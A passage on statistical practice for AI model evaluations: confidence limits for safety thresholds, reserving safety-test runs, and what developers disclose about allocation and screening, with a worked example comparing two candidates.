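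New runs remove the advantage of having four tries, but a model just below the threshold can still pass by luck. The developer can require the lower 95% confidence limit to be above 90%, which takes at least 142 passes in 150 new runs. A model with a true pass rate of 90% would then meet the requirement only 3% of the time. However, a model with a true pass rate of 95% would fail about a third of the time and need a larger test.

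Each model should get a fixed number of safety test runs, even if capability scores guide the rest of the allocation. Otherwise, a slightly less capable but safer model may get too few.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a reported score only if they know how the developer produced it. A release report should give:

- the allocation rule, including any minimum share and how often it changed;
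- the number of runs for each model, separately for screening and confirmation;
- the rules for dropping models and stopping the test, and any departures from them;
- every candidate tried, including those whose scores the developer does not publish;
- whether the models attempted the same items, and whether the final items were new.

A developer could briefly report that it screened four candidates with 100 runs of top-two Thompson sampling, dropped C and D, and named A as the expected winner before testing A and B on 150 new shared items. A passed 81 items and B passed 73. The gap is 5.3 points with a margin of 6.2, so the test does not establish that A is better.

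If the developer also logs the allocation probabilities and results in order, an outsider can recalculate the weighted estimates or run a randomisation test.
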